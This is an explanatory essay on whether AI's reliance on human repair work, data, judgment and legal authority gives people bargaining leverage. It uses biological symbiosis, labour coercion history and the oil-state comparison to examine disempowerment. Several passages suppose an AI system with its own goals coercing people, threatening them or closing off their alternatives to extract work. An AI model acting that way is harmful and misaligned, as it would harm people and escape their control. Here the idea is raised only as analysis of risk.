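# Whether AI's dependence on people gives people lasting leverage

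## The hope that AI will keep needing people

AI runs on machines that people build, power and repair. Its developers also rely on people for training examples, judgments of answer quality, and permission to build and operate. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope this reliance will last and protect people's incomes and political influence as AI grows more capable. Critics reply that the reliance will last only until something cheaper than a person can do the same job.

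AI's reliance on people is most visible in data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. Training a large model takes thousands of machines working in sync, so when one fails, the whole job often halts and the others sit idle. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time to a failure at 15 to 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing), or 80 to 96 failures a day. Many of these failures can be fixed by unplugging a component and plugging it back in, which a person has to do. Without these repairs, the cluster would lose machines every day until it could no longer train anything, and it would stop sooner if nobody fuelled the power plant that supplies it.

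Wen and colleagues at Google have automated the diagnosis of faulty machines, which speeds up technicians' work but doesn't replace them. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline, and the machine goes through many hours of tests. HardwareDx, an AI system, then uses the test results and a map of how the machine's parts connect to identify which of more than 100 replaceable parts is probably at fault, and prescribes a repair. A technician carries out the repair, the tests run again, and the cycle repeats until the machine passes. After too many failed rounds, the case goes to expert technicians, who diagnose the fault themselves. The system cut downtime by 18.3% on Google's GPU machines and by 16.1% on those that use TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

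People supply AI with four functions, and all but the last appear in this repair cycle:

- Physical work: a technician pulls out a faulty network cable and fits a new one.
- Data: experts go through past breakdowns and mark which parts were at fault, so that HardwareDx can learn from their labels. This takes many months for each type of machine.
- Judgment: expert technicians decide what is wrong when the software has run out of useful suggestions.
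- Legal and political authority: a government grants or refuses a company permission to build a data centre and connect it to the grid.

Nobody has counted how many people perform these functions. Cotra and Lee (2026), in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, imagine that a plague has killed everyone and AI systems must repair their own machines, run the power plants, mine quartz and turn it into chips. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, guesses that tens of millions of people sustain existing AI systems, and she wants somebody to map the work in detail. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who discusses the question with her, does not dispute the figure. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reported that a shortage of skilled workers could slow the construction of data centres despite billions in funding.

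A party's *dependence* on a supplier is how much the party would lose if the supplier stopped supplying it. The owner of a data centre depends heavily on technicians as a group but hardly at all on any one of them, since another can take over the shift.

### What the optimists expect

Optimists care about dependence because it can give people *leverage*, the ability to get better terms by credibly threatening to withhold something or impose a cost. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that when AI helps workers do things they could not do before, "people remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power in labor markets" and in politics. Part of his reasoning is that much of what a business needs to know is in its workers' heads, where nobody else can own it or gather it in one place. Workers whose knowledge a company cannot do without can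 ask for more money and a say in decisions.

This claim is conditional, and much of Brynjolfsson's essay is about what happens when the condition fails. When machines copy what workers already do, workers lose economic and political bargaining power, and he thinks companies, engineers and governments all have too much incentive to favor such machines. A society could still share the proceeds of a fully automated economy, but people living on their share would struggle to resist if those who control the technology later decided to reduce that share.

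HardwareDx is a small example of knowledge moving from workers to software. It trains on the experts' labels and on records of which repairs technicians tried and whether the machine then passed its tests. This puts what technicians learned over years of repairs into software that Google owns, and the software can be adapted to new types of machine with little new data. Technicians still do the repairs, but their knowledge of what to repair gives them less bargaining power than it did.

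The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, assumes that AI will one day be better than people at everything. He still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that "the vast majority of humans will have good-paying jobs", because computing power is limited and its owners will save it for the most valuable work. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that this was not a promise, as many readers had taken it to be, and that the good outcome may require laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need to live. His hope may therefore depend on political authority as well as labour, since someone would have to pass and enforce those laws.

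Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that people have a lasting advantage over machines because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. People may, for example, keep paying to hear a human pianist long after a machine plays as well. That seems plausible, but the demand comes from other people. It gives nobody leverage over an AI system that doesn't share their interest in pianists, and it supports the pianist only while the audience has money to spend. The same essay also imagines an end to AI's need for human labour. Once people have made the first million humanoid robots, the robots might run the whole supply chain, from the mines to the chip factories, and build more robots.

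Other reasons for optimism do not depend on people and AI needing each other. Aydin Mohseni (2026) collects several in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to stay subservient however intelligent they become, because people set their goals. Geoffrey Hinton, also a computer scientist, argues that an AI that does not care for people as a mother cares for her baby will replace them. Hinton's concern is *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system acts in people's interests for their own sake and not in exchange for something. A fully aligned system would treat people well even if it had no use for them. The hope that AI will keep needing people matters most where alignment is missing or doubtful, because an AI system that needed people would have a reason to treat them decently whatever it cared about.

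### The cheaper supplier

The critics accept that AI depends on people at present, but they argue that this dependence reflects the available substitutes, which change. A *substitute* is any other way of getting the same function, whether from another supplier or by doing it oneself. For the technician with the network cable, the substitutes include a second technician, a robot arm, and perhaps a machine with so many spare connections that nobody has to open it. Once one of these costs less than the technician, by enough to cover the trouble of switching, the owner has a reason to switch, and threatening to walk out no longer gives the technician leverage. Mohseni writes that dependence protects only a supplier "who cannot be undercut".

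Brynjolfsson would accept that logic, which is close to his own account of what workers lose through automation. The dispute is over whether substitutes will be found for everything people supply, and how soon. Mohseni's argument rests on the assumption that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable, though Mohseni allows that this could be wrong if the economy keeps producing new tasks for people.

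*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) proposes how microbes come to depend on one another in this way. An organism gains by dropping a function that uses up resources when its neighbours already supply enough of it, and it then depends on those neighbours. The paper's main example is *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium that is among the most abundant organisms in the open ocean. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in water filtered to remove other microbes, a few hours of sun produce enough to kill *Prochlorococcus*. Most of its close relatives carry a gene for an enzyme that destroys peroxide. *Prochlorococcus* has lost the gene, which saves it about 0.2% of the iron each cell would otherwise need, and it survives because other microbes destroy the peroxide. They do this to protect themselves, but because peroxide passes easily through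 cell membranes, they also clear it from the surrounding water. The hypothesis is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which carries half the penalty points, so every player tries to avoid it, but someone has to hold it.

The *helper* is the party that supplies a function, and the *beneficiary* is the party that relies on the helper instead of performing the function itself. Neither word implies goodwill. In *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, Hesse and O'Brien (2024) describe a helper as "stuck" with its costly task and see no need to explain the arrangement as cooperation. If the pattern carries over to AI, people are the helpers and AI systems are the beneficiaries.

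The hypothesis applies to AI only in part. *Prochlorococcus* lost an ability that its ancestors had, whereas no AI system has ever been able to mine its own quartz, so AI has been dependent from the start. Technicians can also charge for their work or go on strike, which the microbes that clear the water cannot do. The hypothesis is therefore a better guide to how dependence forms than to what a helper can gain from it.

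### The function, the supplier and the terms

*Prochlorococcus* needs water cleared of peroxide, but any organism that clears it will do. The original account identified the helpers as bacteria that feed on organic matter, but competing phytoplankton also break down peroxide, according to *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*. The claim that AI needs people similarly combines questions that need separate answers, such as whether AI needs certain work done and whether people have to be the ones who do it.

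AI may stop needing some of the functions that people now perform for it. It will probably still need repair, since hardware of any kind eventually fails. But a model that learned entirely by trial and error, with a machine checking the results, would not need people to label examples, however good their labels were.

Even where AI needs a function, it may not need a person to perform it. If a robot could swap cables, repairs would still be needed, but a technician would not. People may well be easier to replace in some of the four functions than in others. A robot can in principle do anything a technician's hands can do, but it is less clear what it would mean for a machine to take over a parliament's authority to pass a law, or whether the people bound by that law would accept this.

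Even where only a person will do, people may not get better terms. "Terms" can mean a wage, a say in decisions, or a guarantee that people end up no worse off than they were before AI, and people can get one of these without the others. It also matters who they are bargaining with. At present that is a company. A technician in a data centre bargains with Google, not with the model running on its machines. Brynjolfsson is concerned with this kind of bargain, between workers and the owners of technology. Mohseni is mostly concerned with a later one, between people and AI systems that pursue goals of their own, though if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. In either case, the value of the work does not determine its price. A technician who reseats one cable may restart a training job worth millions of dollars, and will still earn an ordinary wage if a hundred others in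 the same town could have done it.

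## How biological helpers become necessary and are replaced

Microbes and insects have come to depend on other organisms many times, and many have since replaced those helpers with others. Biologists have worked out some of the conditions that lead to dependence and to replacement, and in one recent experiment they saw a long-standing helper disappear within three generations.

### When dependence pays

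Morris and colleagues give three conditions for a Black Queen dependence. The function must be indispensable to the community and burdensome enough that an organism gains by dropping it. It must also be leaky, meaning that some of the benefit reaches neighbours whether or not the helper gets anything back. Nitrogen fixation, the conversion of nitrogen gas into a form cells can use, seems to meet all three. It takes a great deal of energy, and part of the product escapes from the cells that make it. Fewer than 1% of the ocean's cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) fix nitrogen, although whole communities depend on it.

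A mutant that stops performing a function spreads if *B* is greater than *C*, where *B* is the share of a scarce resource that it saves and *C* is the share of its top growth rate that it loses because its neighbours supply less than it needs. For *Prochlorococcus*, *B* is the 0.2% saving of iron. This advantage is small, but Morris and colleagues calculate that if cells double once a day and neighbours clear enough peroxide, the mutant type would make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years. However, *C* rises as helpers become rarer, and once it reaches *B*, no other organism gains by dropping the function.

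A version of the test for human helpers, who charge wages and can strike, is:

*p* + *qD* < *s*

Here *p* is the price of outside supply, *q* is the chance that it fails, *D* is the damage if it does, and *s* is the cost of self-supply. Dependence is the better option as long as the left side is smaller. Suppose a data centre pays its technicians $10 million a year and faces a 2% yearly chance of a walkout that would cost it $50 million. Its expected cost is $11 million a year, so robots that do the same repairs for $12 million a year are not worth buying. If the technicians organise and the chance of a walkout rises to 10%, the expected cost becomes $15 million, and the robots are worth buying. These figures are invented, but in general a threat that gives helpers leverage also raises the amount that the beneficiary would pay for a substitute.

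Neither test has a term for who the helper is. Morris and colleagues write the amount of the function available to a cell as

*k* = *k*₀ + Σ *NᵢLᵢkᵢ*

where *k*₀ is what the cell still does for itself. For each strain *i* in the surrounding community, *Nᵢ* is the density of its cells, *kᵢ* is the rate at which each cell performs the function, and *Lᵢ* is the share that leaks. Only the total matters to the beneficiary. A few efficient helpers and a crowd of poor ones can give the same *k*.

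Some helpers still protect much better than others. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* describes an experiment that exposed *Prochlorococcus* to as much peroxide as a rainstorm can bring. When *Prochlorococcus* was alone, its cell numbers fell a hundredfold. A competing cyanobacterium, *Synechococcus*, reduced the losses by a factor of ten, and the bacterium *Alteromonas* prevented them, partly because there were more *Alteromonas* cells in the water. If *Prochlorococcus* lost *Alteromonas* but still had *Synechococcus*, it would suffer, but less than it would with no helper.

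The helper is not always the strongest party. Hesse and O'Brien describe an experiment by Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues with two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that lived on different sugars. Both began with a gene for an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic ampicillin. In 15 of 18 evolving populations, the same strain lost its resistance and came to rely on the other. The strain that kept making the enzyme had less natural resistance to ampicillin, so it had more to lose by stopping.

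### When the supply is too small

Leakage often provides too little to live on. Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026), in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, followed individual *E. coli* cells in chambers 40 micrometres wide. About 10% of the cells they loaded were mutants that could not make one amino acid (a building block of proteins), and the rest could make them all. The team tested three kinds of mutant, each lacking a different amino acid. Relying only on their neighbours' leakage, the mutants took about 181 minutes to double, compared with 60 minutes for the normal cells.

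When the researchers added the missing amino acid, the mutants grew faster than cells that still had the gene, doubling in 46 minutes instead of 50. Losing the gene therefore benefited the mutants, but only when the amino acid was plentiful. Mutants also competed with one another for the small amount that leaked from other cells. When the share of mutants among a mutant's nearest neighbours was 10% higher, its growth rate was 7% to 12% lower, depending on the amino acid.

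Ramesh and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate that their cells would have had to leak about 25 times as much for mutants to win on leakage alone. They did not observe any mutants doing so, and they inferred the leakage rate from the mutants' growth instead of measuring it. Their chambers also lacked the amino acids that bursting cells commonly release in nature, where viruses kill an estimated 20% to 40% of marine bacteria every day. The study therefore does not refute the Black Queen Hypothesis, but it narrows the range of places where dependence should evolve.

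### Replacement in insects

Many insects carry bacteria inside their cells that supply nutrients missing from their food. *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* (Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways an insect can lose such a symbiont (a microbe that lives in close partnership with its host). The insect may gain the ability to make the nutrient itself, sometimes by acquiring genes from another species. Its diet may change so that it no longer needs the symbiont. Or a new microbe may replace the old one.

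Planthoppers, a large group of sap-sucking insects, have lost symbionts in at least two of these ways. Their ancestors carried two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, which make amino acids that sap lacks. *Sulcia* has lived in planthoppers and their relatives for about 300 million years. Michalik, Castillo Franco and colleagues (2023), in *Variable organization of symbiont-containing tissue across planthoppers hosting different heritable endosymbionts*, examined 44 species from 15 families and found *Sulcia* in only 66% and *Vidania* in 77%. The ten species with neither carried fungi, which appear to have taken over their role. In one family, *Sulcia* has disappeared with no obvious replacement. Michalik and colleagues suggest that the young of these species depend less on symbionts because they feed on fungi in their surroundings, which are a more balanced diet than sap.

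The percentages depend on which species a survey includes, and two earlier surveys found both bacteria in even fewer. They also can't show how quickly the losses happened, because the losses are spread over as much as 200 million years. But they do show that a partnership can end even when it is very old and supplies something essential.

Krüsemer and colleagues saw one such partnership end much faster in the saw-toothed grain beetle. The beetle carries a bacterium, *Shikimatogenerans*, which supplies the raw material for tyrosine, an amino acid that the beetle needs to build and darken its outer shell. The researchers injected each female with about 6,000 cells of another bacterium, *Sodalis praecaptivus*, using a strain that glows red under the microscope. Control females received salt water. A week later, every surviving female given *Sodalis* glowed. The bacterium had also reached the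 ovaries, and infected mothers passed it to 93.75% of their offspring. Fathers did not pass it on.

Among the first generation of offspring, 2 of the 12 infected beetles the team sampled for microscopy had already lost *Shikimatogenerans*. By the third generation, all six infected insects examined (five adults and a pupa) had lost it, while the control beetles still had theirs. Krüsemer and colleagues suspect that *Sodalis* ate the nutrients the beetle provides for its native symbiont. *Shikimatogenerans* has lost most of its genes during its long life inside beetles, and it barely reacted to *Sodalis*, with none of its genes changing in activity by a factor of two or more.

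Almost none of the infected female beetles survived the 80 days of observation, compared with 80% of the control females. More than half of the infected females had died by day 50. Infected females also produced fewer larvae. Their adult offspring had paler shells, which suggests a shortage of tyrosine, but the shells were no thinner.

A worse helper can therefore displace a better one. The inequality above describes what benefits the beneficiary, but *Sodalis* harmed the beetle and spread anyway because it could get into the eggs. Something similar could happen to workers. Brynjolfsson argues that companies and governments have too much incentive to favour machines that copy people. If he is right, a machine may take over a job even where society would be better off keeping the person.

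The experiment did not achieve a full replacement by the four criteria Krüsemer and colleagues set. The new microbe must persist in the host and pass reliably to the next generation, the old one must disappear, and the newcomer must take over its role and bring the host a net benefit. *Sodalis* met all but the last. It might still evolve into a useful partner, since a microbe that travels only from mother to offspring does better when its host does. The sample was only six insects, the few infected beetles that survived that long. The beetle can also live without *Shikimatogenerans* in a laboratory, where it faces no enemies and little risk of drying out. An insect that could not survive between losing one helper and gaining another would have died before anyone could record a displacement.

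### Partnerships that last

Mitochondria, the helpers that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. They remain in some form in almost every eukaryotic cell, the type that makes up animals, plants and fungi. Most of the original bacterium's genes have since moved to the host's nucleus or disappeared. According to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*, the host cell now makes more than 95% of mitochondrial proteins outside the mitochondrion, which then imports them. Because mitochondria can no longer live on their own, they are not an encouraging precedent for any optimist who hopes people will keep some independence as well as a role.

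The arrival of a partial substitute does not by itself show that the older helper is being replaced. *Unity Makes Strength* (Gil and Latorre, 2019) describes an example in aphids, which have relied on the bacterium *Buchnera* for about 200 million years. If researchers remove *Buchnera* with antibiotics, the aphids grow abnormally, fail to reproduce and die early. In the cedar aphid, *Buchnera* has lost most of the genes for making the amino acid tryptophan, and a healthier-looking bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, lives alongside it. Biologists expected *Serratia* to replace *Buchnera*, but its genome showed that the aphid needs both, because *Serratia* cannot carry out the first steps of making tryptophan and *Buchnera* still does. HardwareDx and the technicians at Google divide repair work in a similar way, with the software making the diagnosis and a person swapping the part.

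In 2016 Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals, has no mitochondria. A search of its genome found no mitochondrial proteins, and nobody had seen anything like a mitochondrion in its cells under an electron microscope, according to *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*. Its survival without mitochondria was surprising because cells need iron–sulfur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins use to do their work. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* reports that assembling these clusters was the only biosynthetic function biologists had found in every mitochondrion-like structure they had studied.

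*Monocercomonoides*, which has no mitochondrion, assembles iron–sulfur clusters by another pathway, whose genes its ancestors apparently acquired from bacteria. They probably acquired these genes before losing the mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* bases this order on the closest relative of *Monocercomonoides*, *Paratrimastix*, which has both the bacterial pathway and a reduced mitochondrion.

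*Paratrimastix* also shows that replacing a helper's main function may not be enough to make the helper dispensable. It appears to keep its shrunken mitochondrion for one remaining task in amino acid processing. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* suggests that losing this task was probably the last step before the organelle vanished in the *Monocercomonoides* line. *Gregarine single-cell transcriptomics reveals differential mitochondrial remodeling and adaptation in apicomplexans* lists several other organisms that have also swapped in bacterial pathways without losing the organelle entirely. At least two relatives of *Monocercomonoides* also lack mitochondria, which dates the loss to at least 100 million years ago, and the group has flourished without them since.

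By the same logic, an AI system that could do without human labour, data and judgment would still depend on people if it needed their legal authority. That dependence would protect people as a group, though perhaps only the few who exercise that authority would have bargaining power.

### How well the analogy fits AI

AI became dependent on people without losing abilities, unlike *Prochlorococcus*. Hesse and O'Brien mention another route to dependence that fits AI better, in which an organism gains the ability to use something its neighbours already release. Language models began in roughly this way, by learning from text that people had written for one another.

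How a dependence arises affects how long it is likely to last. The gene that *Prochlorococcus* lost often moves between species of bacteria, yet no *Prochlorococcus* sequenced by 2012 had regained it. Morris and colleagues take this as a sign that regaining the gene would bring no net benefit. AI developers, in contrast, are steadily adding abilities to their systems, and they don't have to undo an earlier loss to do so. Gene loss may be a better model for people who hand their work to AI and gradually forget how to do it themselves.

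People, unlike microbes, can also refuse to help, for instance by withholding a repair or a building permit. Other things they supply are leaky in the biological sense. They cannot easily take back text they have already published, and the power grids they run serve their own homes as well as data centres, so a shutdown would hurt them too.

Where refusal is possible, a bargaining model is a better guide to its value than microbiology. The closest biological parallel is a pair of microbes that each come to need something the other leaks. Each can then gain by producing more than it needs, because the surplus feeds the partner it relies on. Hesse and O'Brien count this as true cooperation. It resembles what the optimists hope for, but each side has a reason to support the other only while neither can get what it needs more easily elsewhere.

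The largest difference is that companies look for substitutes on purpose. In evolution, a substitute appears only when the right mutation, infection or gene transfer happens to occur, and *Monocercomonoides* could not search for a bacterial pathway. Google's engineers set out to automate the diagnosis of broken machines because diagnosis was slow. A company can also test a robot for a year while its technicians keep working, whereas an *E. coli* cell that loses a gene too early cannot undo the loss. The decline of working horses is a closer parallel in this respect, because their owners chose to replace them.

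For these reasons, the long survival of mitochondria or *Buchnera* is weak evidence that AI will keep needing people for long. The biological record better supports the critics' narrower claim that a function can remain essential while its supplier changes. It is a poor guide to how soon or how late people might be replaced, because people can plan too. Technicians who learn that their employer is testing robots can ask for better terms before the robots are ready, and voters can ask for laws restricting the robots.

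## Being needed and being able to bargain

Technicians and voters can ask for better terms, but their success depends only partly on how badly the other side needs them. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) set out a simple theory of what else matters. He treated power as part of a relationship, so calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom.

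### Emerson's theory

If A supplies something that B wants, then

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

Here *P* is A's power over B, meaning how much of B's resistance A could overcome, and *D* is B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere. The more B must give up to use an alternative, the less that alternative reduces B's dependence. Emerson gave no exact formula because he thought only observation could settle how desire and availability combine.

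Emerson illustrates the theory with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. B is as good a playmate as before, but A now has somebody else to play with, and Emerson expects A to slowly start getting its way. A repair robot would weaken a technician's position in the same way, even if the technician worked as well as ever.

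Emerson also asks whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He thinks scarcity is decisive, as it is in setting a technician's wage.

When two parties depend on each other, each has power over the other equal to the other's dependence on it. Emerson calls the difference between their power a power advantage. Weaker parties can reduce the stronger party's advantage by dealing with it as a single group, as in his example of organised labour, so that it has nobody else to turn to.

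The theory implies four conditions for leverage:

- The function matters: few people will pay much to keep a service they could easily do without.
- Substitutes are poor: a beneficiary with a good alternative can ignore the threat.
- The suppliers can act together: otherwise the beneficiary replaces whoever refuses with somebody who agrees. A united group with no outside competitors is a *chokepoint*, meaning the only source of an input, and chokepoints are central to formal models of bargaining between people and AI.
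- The suppliers can afford to refuse: a threat to stop work is hard to believe from somebody who would go hungry first.

### Needed but unable to refuse

Slavery was the basis of the plantation economies of the Caribbean and the southern United States, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) note in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. Planters depended heavily on enslaved workers, but those workers had almost no leverage because their owners could make refusal far more painful than work. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue did force a change, but through an armed revolt that began in 1791.

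Acemoglu and Wolitzky model this by changing a standard theory of employment in two ways. Workers have no wealth and employers can punish them as well as pay them, and employers can also make it more painful to refuse the job. The second change is new to their model and produces its main results. A worker who turns down an ordinary job gets *ū*, the value of the best alternative. A coercive employer first invests in what the model calls guns, *g*, which can also mean guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. A worker who refuses now gets only

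*ū* − *g*

and will accept any offer worth at least that much. Suppose a worker could live elsewhere at a value of 10, but the employer can inflict 6 worth of harm on anyone who leaves. The worker will then accept an offer worth 4.

In this model, coerced workers are worse off when their labour is more valuable. An employer with more productive land wants more effort and would normally have to reward it. Coercion lets the employer avoid some of those payments, so the employer gains more from coercion when effort is more valuable. In standard models of free labour, workers usually gain from having a more productive employer, but this model implies that being needed can hurt people who cannot refuse.

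Employers can also make refusing work harder without acting against the workers themselves. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, studies 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from emancipation in 1838 until 1913. In its model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail people who farm small plots without title. This makes life outside the plantations worse and lets the owners pay less.

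These cases weaken the hope that an AI system that needed people would have a reason to treat them decently, whatever its goals. Such a system would need people alive and able to work. It could pay for their work, but if it had the means, it could also get it by threatening them or closing off their alternatives.

### Scarce labour in England and eastern Europe

The Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century and made the survivors' labour scarce. English workers gained, though not at once. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) reports that real wages fell by about 20% in the first two years, as markets broke down and prices rose. The government also tried to hold wages down with an ordinance in 1349 and a statute in 1351. Mark Bailey's *Regulation of the rural market in waged labour in fourteenth-century England*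 examines their effects. The limits worked fairly well in the 1350s but less well afterwards. Real wages then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century.

Serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord and his land, declined over the same period. About half of England's people were serfs in 1300 and about 35% in 1400, and by 1500 only a few thousand remained. On the 28 manors for which Jedwab and colleagues cite detailed evidence, serfdom declined mainly because peasants moved away, and much less because they revolted or lords formally freed them. Employers also came to treat workers differently. Farm accounts show that from the 1370s they increasingly paid in cash instead of goods and recorded workers by name, according to *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2024).

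English labourers got these gains without a union because their employers failed to stay united. Landlords as a group wanted low wages, but each also wanted his own harvest brought in, so many paid the going rate. Suppliers therefore most need to act together when buyers do. Technicians who can choose between rival AI companies benefit from the same kind of competition. They might lose that benefit if they dealt with many copies of one AI system that did not bid against each other.

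Landlords in eastern Europe tightened serfdom or imposed it for the first time, mostly after 1500. Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) offers an explanation based mainly on Russia. Where land is free, peasants will not work for a landlord for less than they could make on their own farms, which leaves the landlord no profit. Domar concludes that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. The Russian state needed landowners who could serve as soldiers, so over the century after 1550 it gradually took away the peasants' right to move and made them serfs.

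Domar admitted that his theory did little to explain England, where scarce labour did not bring serfdom back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the difference by arguing that scarcity makes coercion more profitable, because each worker's output is more valuable, but also harder, because workers have better alternatives. Coercion increases when the first effect is larger. Western Europe had more towns where a runaway serf might find work, and some competed for migrants, as Orvieto in Italy did by offering them citizenship and ten years without taxes. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western demand for its grain made forced labour more profitable.

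Politics may have mattered as much as towns. Jedwab and colleagues describe Peters's argument that rulers in the west could pay for armies with taxes and loans, whereas weaker rulers relied on nobles to fight for them and gave the nobles control over peasants in return. The long gap between the plague and the spread of eastern serfdom also makes it hard to treat the two regions as a clean experiment. But the regions show that the same shortage of workers can lead to higher wages or to less freedom, depending on whether workers can leave.

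Even in England the gains were partly temporary. Real wages fell again as the population recovered and labour became less scarce. AI could make labour plentiful much faster, since copying a trained system takes far less time than raising a child.

### When a substitute is good enough

During the Black Death, many Christians blamed Jews for the disease, and mobs and local authorities killed or expelled about half of Europe's known Jewish communities. Jedwab and colleagues studied 124 cities to test whether being needed protected Jews. Cities where the plague killed more people were less likely to persecute them, apparently because a city in greater trouble needed Jewish lenders, merchants and doctors more. This protection was 50% stronger in cities with recorded Jewish moneylending, but it disappeared where other lenders worked nearby. It was also weaker near places where people had accused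 Jews of murdering Christian children, so even providing an essential service did not reliably protect people from hatred.

The Reformation again changed the supply of substitutes for Jewish moneylenders. The Catholic Church banned Christians from lending at interest, which had left much of the business to Jews, but Protestants were more tolerant of it. In *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, Becker and Pascali (2018) studied German cities from 1300 to 1900. After the Reformation, killings and expulsions of Jews increased in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, and the shift was largest in cities where Jews had previously been moneylenders.

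Martin Luther's hatred of Jews could also explain the change. Becker and Pascali answer that the shift was stronger in areas with Calvinist rulers, although John Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Luther and more accepting of interest. This supports their economic explanation, in which Jewish lenders could still lend but their neighbours no longer needed them to, though it doesn't rule out the religious one.

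Thousands of American air traffic controllers lost their jobs in 1981 even though they had a union and did work that airlines could not do without. According to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* (2021), their union, PATCO, wanted a shorter week, higher pay and better pensions, at a total cost of $770 million, and rejected an offer worth $40 million. More than 12,000 controllers walked out on 3 August, breaking a law against strikes by government employees. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then fired those who stayed out, about 11,000 according to JURIST's *President Reagan fired 11,000 striking air traffic controllers* (2009).

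The government replaced the striking controllers with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 from the military. Within two days, air traffic was back to 75% of normal, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. Officials and airlines could act so quickly because they had planned for a strike long before, after PATCO won benefits in the 1970s through slowdowns and coordinated sick leave. The union's earlier leverage had given the government a reason to prepare a substitute, much as a higher risk of a walkout would give a data centre's owner more reason to buy robots.

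The replacement workforce was not as good as the old one, and the shortage lasted for years. GAO's *Aviation Safety* reported that only 66% of controllers were fully qualified, compared with a goal of 75%. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1987) reported that the number of fully qualified controllers was still below its level before the strike. But the government could manage with a weaker workforce for longer than most strikers could go without a wage. The strikers also faced an unusually strong employer, which could enforce a legal ban on their strike and refused to rehire them until 1993.

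The controllers had some leverage before they went on strike. In June 1981 their leaders negotiated a raise of up to 11%, but the members voted it down. Other workers in a strong position have done better. US dockworkers, for example, won contract limits on automation. PATCO's members seem to have judged the importance of their work more accurately than how long others could do it without them.

### What societies need from people

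A similar argument applies to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. For example, a government that relies on workers' taxes has a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and reasonably content.

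The economic argument starts with consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour, which have made up about 60% for more than a century. Companies mostly sell things that people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink, and companies have less reason to produce what people want unless someone gives people another source of income.

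This can happen without any AI system rebelling. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets faster AI systems decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread, because companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws can then help them grow. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and power.

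Slavery is a problem for the argument, since plantation societies needed their workers and treated them terribly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that systems that relied on people have done abhorrent things, but point out that such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This is a much weaker protection than good wages or a vote. It suggests that the need for people has set a minimum standard of treatment, while laws, elections and people's freedom to leave have provided much of the protection above it.

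Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people whose labour they no longer need, which shows that political rights and family ties can protect people who do not work. However, pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves. No society has yet had to decide how to treat its people when it needed hardly any of them to work, so neither side can point to a direct test.

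### The comparison with oil

Countries that depend on oil revenue come closest to such a test, because a small workforce can produce most of the government's income. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. One explanation is that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so citizens press less hard for a say in how they are governed. Such governments can also spend more on police and soldiers to suppress people who demand a say.

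Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) extend this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that companies and governments will have less reason to invest in schools, health or anything else that makes people productive if they can get their income from AI systems instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that a state whose taxes came mainly from AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens were represented.

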